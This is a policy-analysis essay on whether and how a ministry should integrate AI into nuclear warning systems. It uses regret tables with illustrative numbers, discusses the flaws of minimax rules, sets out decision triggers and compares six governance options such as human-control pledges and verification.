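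One obstacle is the lack of a suitable model. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis. Robust decision making can work with a crude model because it is meant to find weaknesses rather than make predictions. But testing can't reveal a type of failure that the model's designers left out, and outsiders don't know enough about warning centres to be confident that they have included every important type.

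The other obstacles are inside governments. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes six of them in the United States. All the armed services have to negotiate and approve the Pentagon's planning scenarios. Nobody then wants to reopen the set, because a new scenario might threaten some service's programme. As a result, scenarios that were meant to keep uncertainty in view end up hiding it. Popper also describes how caveats disappear from reports as they move up an organisation, since senior officials receive summaries and often cannot examine the underlying analysis. Software that turns several sensor readings into one score would also hide uncertainty from them, and would do so faster.

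### Planning by capability

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply related ideas to AI in general. In capability-based planning, a government asks what it would need to be able to do in a range of crises, instead of asking which is most likely. Britain's experience shows why this might help. Pandemic influenza was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms.

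Mengesha and colleagues use four classes of scenario: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological threats, and AI-assisted cyber threats. They describe each class with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. Choosing the questions in advance reduces the risk that planners write variations on one threat. For example, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios that the US government once used for national emergencies involved terrorism.

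The researchers then rate each capability in each scenario. They first ask whether it applies, whether a government could use it in time, and whether it is indispensable. If it applies, they score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, such as counting only capabilities that have no substitute.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could start developing these capabilities without first deciding how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules require an effectiveness score of at least 2, so their agreement partly reflects this shared requirement. The other rule counts only capabilities that score 3, meaning they would stop the crisis, and it produces a different ranking.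 Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of the scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and regards the rankings as illustrative. None of its four classes is about nuclear warning. A military version could cover, for instance, whether a warning centre could disconnect one program within an hour and keep working, and who would have the authority to order the disconnection. A government could run a drill to find out, however likely it thinks a failure is.

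### A regret table for nuclear warning

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the rest of the method. A ministry is considering AI for its nuclear warning system. It could integrate the software quickly, exclude it, or integrate it in stages, with tests at each stage and a minimum time for any launch decision. The software may be reliable, or it may be brittle, meaning that it passes its tests but fails in unfamiliar conditions. Rival states may show restraint or race to adopt similar systems. The table gives each option's loss in three possible worlds, with the regret in brackets.

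| Option | AI reliable, rivals restrained | AI reliable, rivals racing | AI brittle, rivals racing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast integration | 0 (0) | 10 (0) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Exclusion | 15 (15) | 40 (30) | 30 (0) | 30 |
| Staged integration | 5 (5) | 20 (10) | 35 (5) | 10 |

Exclusion has a loss of 30 even when AI is brittle, because a rival's faulty software could still start a war. Staging does slightly worse in that case, because the tests would miss some faults.

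The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is staged integration, whose largest regret is 10. It is not the best option in any of the three worlds, but it is never far from the best.

Probabilities can add to this without anyone having to agree on them. Suppose that the two worlds with reliable AI are equally likely and the brittle world has probability *p*. The expected losses are

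fast integration: 5 + 95*p*

staged integration: 12.5 + 22.5*p*

exclusion: 27.5 + 2.5*p*.

Fast integration is best if *p*, the chance of brittle AI, is below about 10%, staged integration is best from there up to 75%, and exclusion is best above that. An official who puts *p* at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 60% disagree seriously, but both should choose staged integration.

### An option nobody chooses can change the result

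Minimax regret has a well-known flaw. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option of immediately scrapping every missile the country could launch on warning. Its losses are 60, 90 and 0. It does very badly if AI is reliable, because the country has weakened its deterrent for little benefit, but in the brittle world a false alarm can't trigger a launch.

The largest regret for this option is 80, so the ministry would not choose it. But adding it lowers the best available loss in the brittle world from 30 to 0, which raises every other option's regret there by 30. The largest regret is now 100 for fast integration, 35 for staging and 30 for exclusion. The ministry should therefore switch from staging to exclusion, although the losses under both are the same as before.

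The switch looks even stranger when we add probabilities. With the fourth option available, staging has a lower expected loss than exclusion whenever *p* is below 75%, and scrapping the missiles beats both when *p* is above about 64%. If the two worlds with reliable AI are equally likely, the rule selects exclusion even though it is not the best choice at any value of *p*.

Economists call this opportunity dependence. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) cites work on it, as well as applications of the rule to flood defence, waste management and climate policy. One could argue that the switch is reasonable because the fourth option shows how much harm was avoidable in the brittle world. But opportunity dependence also lets anyone who controls the list of options change the outcome, which is a serious problem in a ministry where different services want different results.

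A ministry could avoid the flaw by minimising the largest loss instead of the largest regret. Staging has the smallest worst-case loss, 35, whether or not the fourth option is on the list. But *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) warns that choices based on the worst case alone are often too conservative. Such choices can also depend on trivial differences. Suppose the ministry adds a world in which war comes whatever it does, with losses of 1,001 for fast integration, 1,000 for staging and 999 for exclusion. The worst-case rule would then favour exclusion because its loss is one unit smaller than staging's, even though the regrets in that world would be only 2, 1 and 0.

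There is also a formal argument for minimizing regret. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), a paper on training AI agents, proves that minimax regret leads to success in every scenario where success is possible, provided that success and failure are clearly separate and that a single option can succeed in all of those scenarios. The worst-case rule offers no such guarantee. Avoiding nuclear war is clearly a success, but there may be no single policy that avoids it in every scenario where it can be avoided.

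The safest practice is probably to fix the list of options before anyone estimates the losses, and then to repeat the calculation, removing one option at a time. The ministry should know if the choice changes. It can also set an absolute limit, such as a loss of no more than 35, and count the worlds in which each option meets it. Staging meets that limit in all three worlds, while fast integration and exclusion each meet it in two. Adding an option can't change those counts, though somebody still has to justify the limit.

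### Unequal costs of error

The 10% threshold between fast and staged integration shows how unequal errors affect a decision. If caution proves unnecessary, it adds a loss *c*. If it proves necessary, it prevents a loss *d*. Caution is then worthwhile when the chance of danger is above

*c* / (*c* + *d*).

Staging adds an average loss of 7.5 if AI is reliable and prevents a loss of 65 if it is brittle, so staging has the lower expected loss when the probability that AI is brittle is above 7.5/72.5, or about 10%.

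Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider this kind of argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They give a case on each side. If AGI comes early and governments have not prepared, the harm could be severe, whereas early spending on expertise and monitoring would be useful even if AGI comes later. But caution takes money from present problems, and badly designed rules can block useful research and defensive tools. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that the rules prevented.

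Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument can justify almost any precaution if taken to extremes. In the invented example, raising the loss from fast integration in the brittle world from 100 to 10,000 would lower the threshold for staging from 10% to about 1 in 1,300. The same form of argument can justify haste, as when the Pentagon treats a rival's lead as the catastrophe and claims that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Anyone who uses the argument should therefore state both losses, so that others can check how much the conclusion depends on a single large number.

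They recommend looking first for actions that are useful across scenarios, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Actions that make sense only under a particular forecast should come with a plan for reconsidering them. On security, they advise governments to respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, without waiting for wide use, and to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. For nuclear warning this is a reason to start testing early. It is not a reason to connect the software early. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised.)

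### Triggers for changing course

A trigger links a signpost to a decision. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink plans that assume slow progress if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one caused a large change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people dispute their meaning when the time comes.

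A small calculation supports their caution. Suppose a ministry plants 20 false alarms in each month's drills, its officers normally catch 90% of them, and the software is switched off whenever they catch 15 or fewer. Bad luck alone would trigger a shutdown in about 4% of months, and at least once in about 41% of years. The rule would still be useful, because if the officers' true rate fell to 70%, it would trigger a shutdown in 76% of months. But switching off a nuclear warning tool by mistake every few years could be dangerous, especially during a crisis.

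A trigger that leads only to a meeting has the opposite weakness, since the meeting may decide nothing. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over whether someone has crossed a threshold can block action altogether. A reasonable compromise is to specify in advance who must decide, by what date, and what happens if they don't. If a month of drills goes badly, for example, the software could go back to running alongside the live system 30 days later unless a named official gives written reasons for keeping it in live use. Such a default would have forced planners to argue again for launch under attack, the "interim measure" of 1979, before they extended it.

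### Six governance options

We can put the options that governments are discussing through the same questions.

| Option | Where it fails | What keeps it reversible | Signpost for revising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | AI is brittle, and a person approves a launch because of false information | It involves no equipment, so leaders can change or extend it | Officers in drills accept most planted false alarms |
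| Limits on AI in NC3 | AI is reliable and rivals race, so the state gives up better warning | A review date, and trials outside the live system | In trials, software keeps catching false alarms that crews miss |
| Testing standards | AI is brittle, and the crisis differs from every test | The old procedure and its staff stay in place | A failure in service that no test predicted, or frequent waivers |
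| Crisis channels | The sender does not know the facts, or the receiver does not believe them | Either side can leave at little cost | A government learns of an incident from the press |
| Longer decision time | A real attack threatens missiles that the country needs for retaliation | A leader can restore prompt launch by order | Missile submarines become easier to find |
| Verification | A rival keeps a second version of the software hidden | Inspections start with a few sites and little secret data | A refused visit, or inspectors who reach different conclusions about the same program |

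A pledge of human control and a testing standard both fail in the brittle world scenario, so adopting them together gives less protection than it seems. If software wrongly assesses a crisis unlike any in its tests, the officer who has to approve the alert sees the same wrong assessment. Longer decision time would add more protection because it gives officers a chance to find errors the tests missed.

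A limit on AI in NC3 is most effective in the scenarios where tests are least effective, but it is hard to word. If it covers only the warning centre, software can still affect the intelligence reports that the centre receives. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the United States is replacing or modernising nearly every part of its nuclear forces, at an estimated cost of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. It is far cheaper to put terms on data access and separate feeds into the contracts for this work now than to add them once the equipment is in service.

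Crisis channels are a low-regret choice because they are cheap and could help in all three worlds. Requiring companies to report incidents quickly would help the sender of a crisis message learn the facts, which was difficult after the Hugging Face break-in. It would do less to persuade a receiver who doesn't believe the message, as happened in Proud Prophet.

A policy of allowing more time for decisions is easy to reverse, which is both an advantage and a danger. A leader who cancels the delay during a crisis might alarm a rival as much as one who raises the alert level. The policy also depends on submarines or other forces that would survive an attack. If those forces became vulnerable, the government would have to either protect them better or shorten the delay, and it should decide in advance which it would do.

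Verification poses the hardest technical problem. Inspectors under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles could distinguish the prohibited SS-20 from the similar SS-25 by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept. It discusses confidence-building measures that governments can try before formal limits, such as exchanging information about military AI research. These would be a sensible start, particularly since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They would also let each side stop before revealing much, which matters because a side cannot hide a weakness again once its rival has seen it.

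Governments should start with the least demanding measures. They can set up channels, run drills with planted false alarms and secure access to raw sensor data without deciding which of the three worlds they are in. Limiting AI in warning and lengthening decision time are more demanding, because these measures could leave a government worse off if AI proves reliable and its rivals race. They therefore have the greatest need for review dates and triggers.

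### Whether the invented losses decide the result

The losses in the table are made up, and the analyst could have chosen them to make any option win, but the analyst can still check how much each number matters. With the other losses unchanged, fast integration beats staging under minimax regret only if its loss in the brittle world is below 40 instead of 100. Exclusion beats staging only if staging's loss in the brittle world is above 60 instead of 35, and 60 is twice the loss from exclusion. A critic who prefers exclusion would therefore have to explain why staging, with its tests, retained staff and minimum decision time, would still lead to more than twice the loss of having no AI. Engineers and officers can use evidence to discuss that question, even if they would never agree on the number 35.

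The result also depends on which worlds the table includes. The table leaves out a world in which AI is brittle but rivals are restrained. If the losses in that world are 60 for fast integration, 10 for exclusion and 15 for staging, staging still ranks first when it is added, but leaving out other worlds might matter more.

The table also has a deeper problem, which is that it treats a rival's behaviour as independent of the ministry's choice. Suppose the rival races only if the ministry integrates fast. The ministry must then choose between fast integration with a racing rival, for a loss of 10, and staging with a restrained one, for a loss of 5. Staging is better in this case even if the software works perfectly, although fast integration has the lower loss in both of the table's worlds with reliable AI (0 against 5 with a restrained rival, and 10 against 20 with a racing one). A full study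 would need to model how rivals respond to the ministry's choice, and crisis games could help with this.

### Restraint has regrets too

Critics of caution argue that keeping AI out of nuclear systems also has consequences. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* suggests that software could model China's leaders to help American planners judge how China might respond to different strikes and find options that do not risk a general nuclear war. If such a tool worked, a country without it might choose a strike that provokes a far stronger response than it expected.

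The tool could help, but this is one of the less convincing uses, because Jensen and colleagues got inconsistent advice from models and there has been no nuclear war to test such a tool against. It could also make a limited nuclear strike look safer than it is. The case for better warning software is stronger, because the present system has its own dangers, including false alarms like the one in November 1979, which did not involve AI. A government that excludes software that would have prevented the next false alarm has made a mistake, even if nobody ever learns of it.

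The Arms Control Association suggests that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. The principle is most useful for choices that are hard to undo. A ministry that excludes good software can reconsider after another year of trials, but it may not get the chance to reconsider if it integrates bad software. Exclusion can also become hard to reverse if the engineers who understand the technology leave and the rules stay in force after the reasons for them are gone.

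A ministry that excludes AI from live warning should therefore keep running it on recorded data and in drills, where nobody acts on the output. If the software regularly identifies false alarms faster than the crews do, the ministry has evidence of what it loses by excluding AI. The tests can also show, without putting anyone at risk, whether the software reports attacks that aren't happening.
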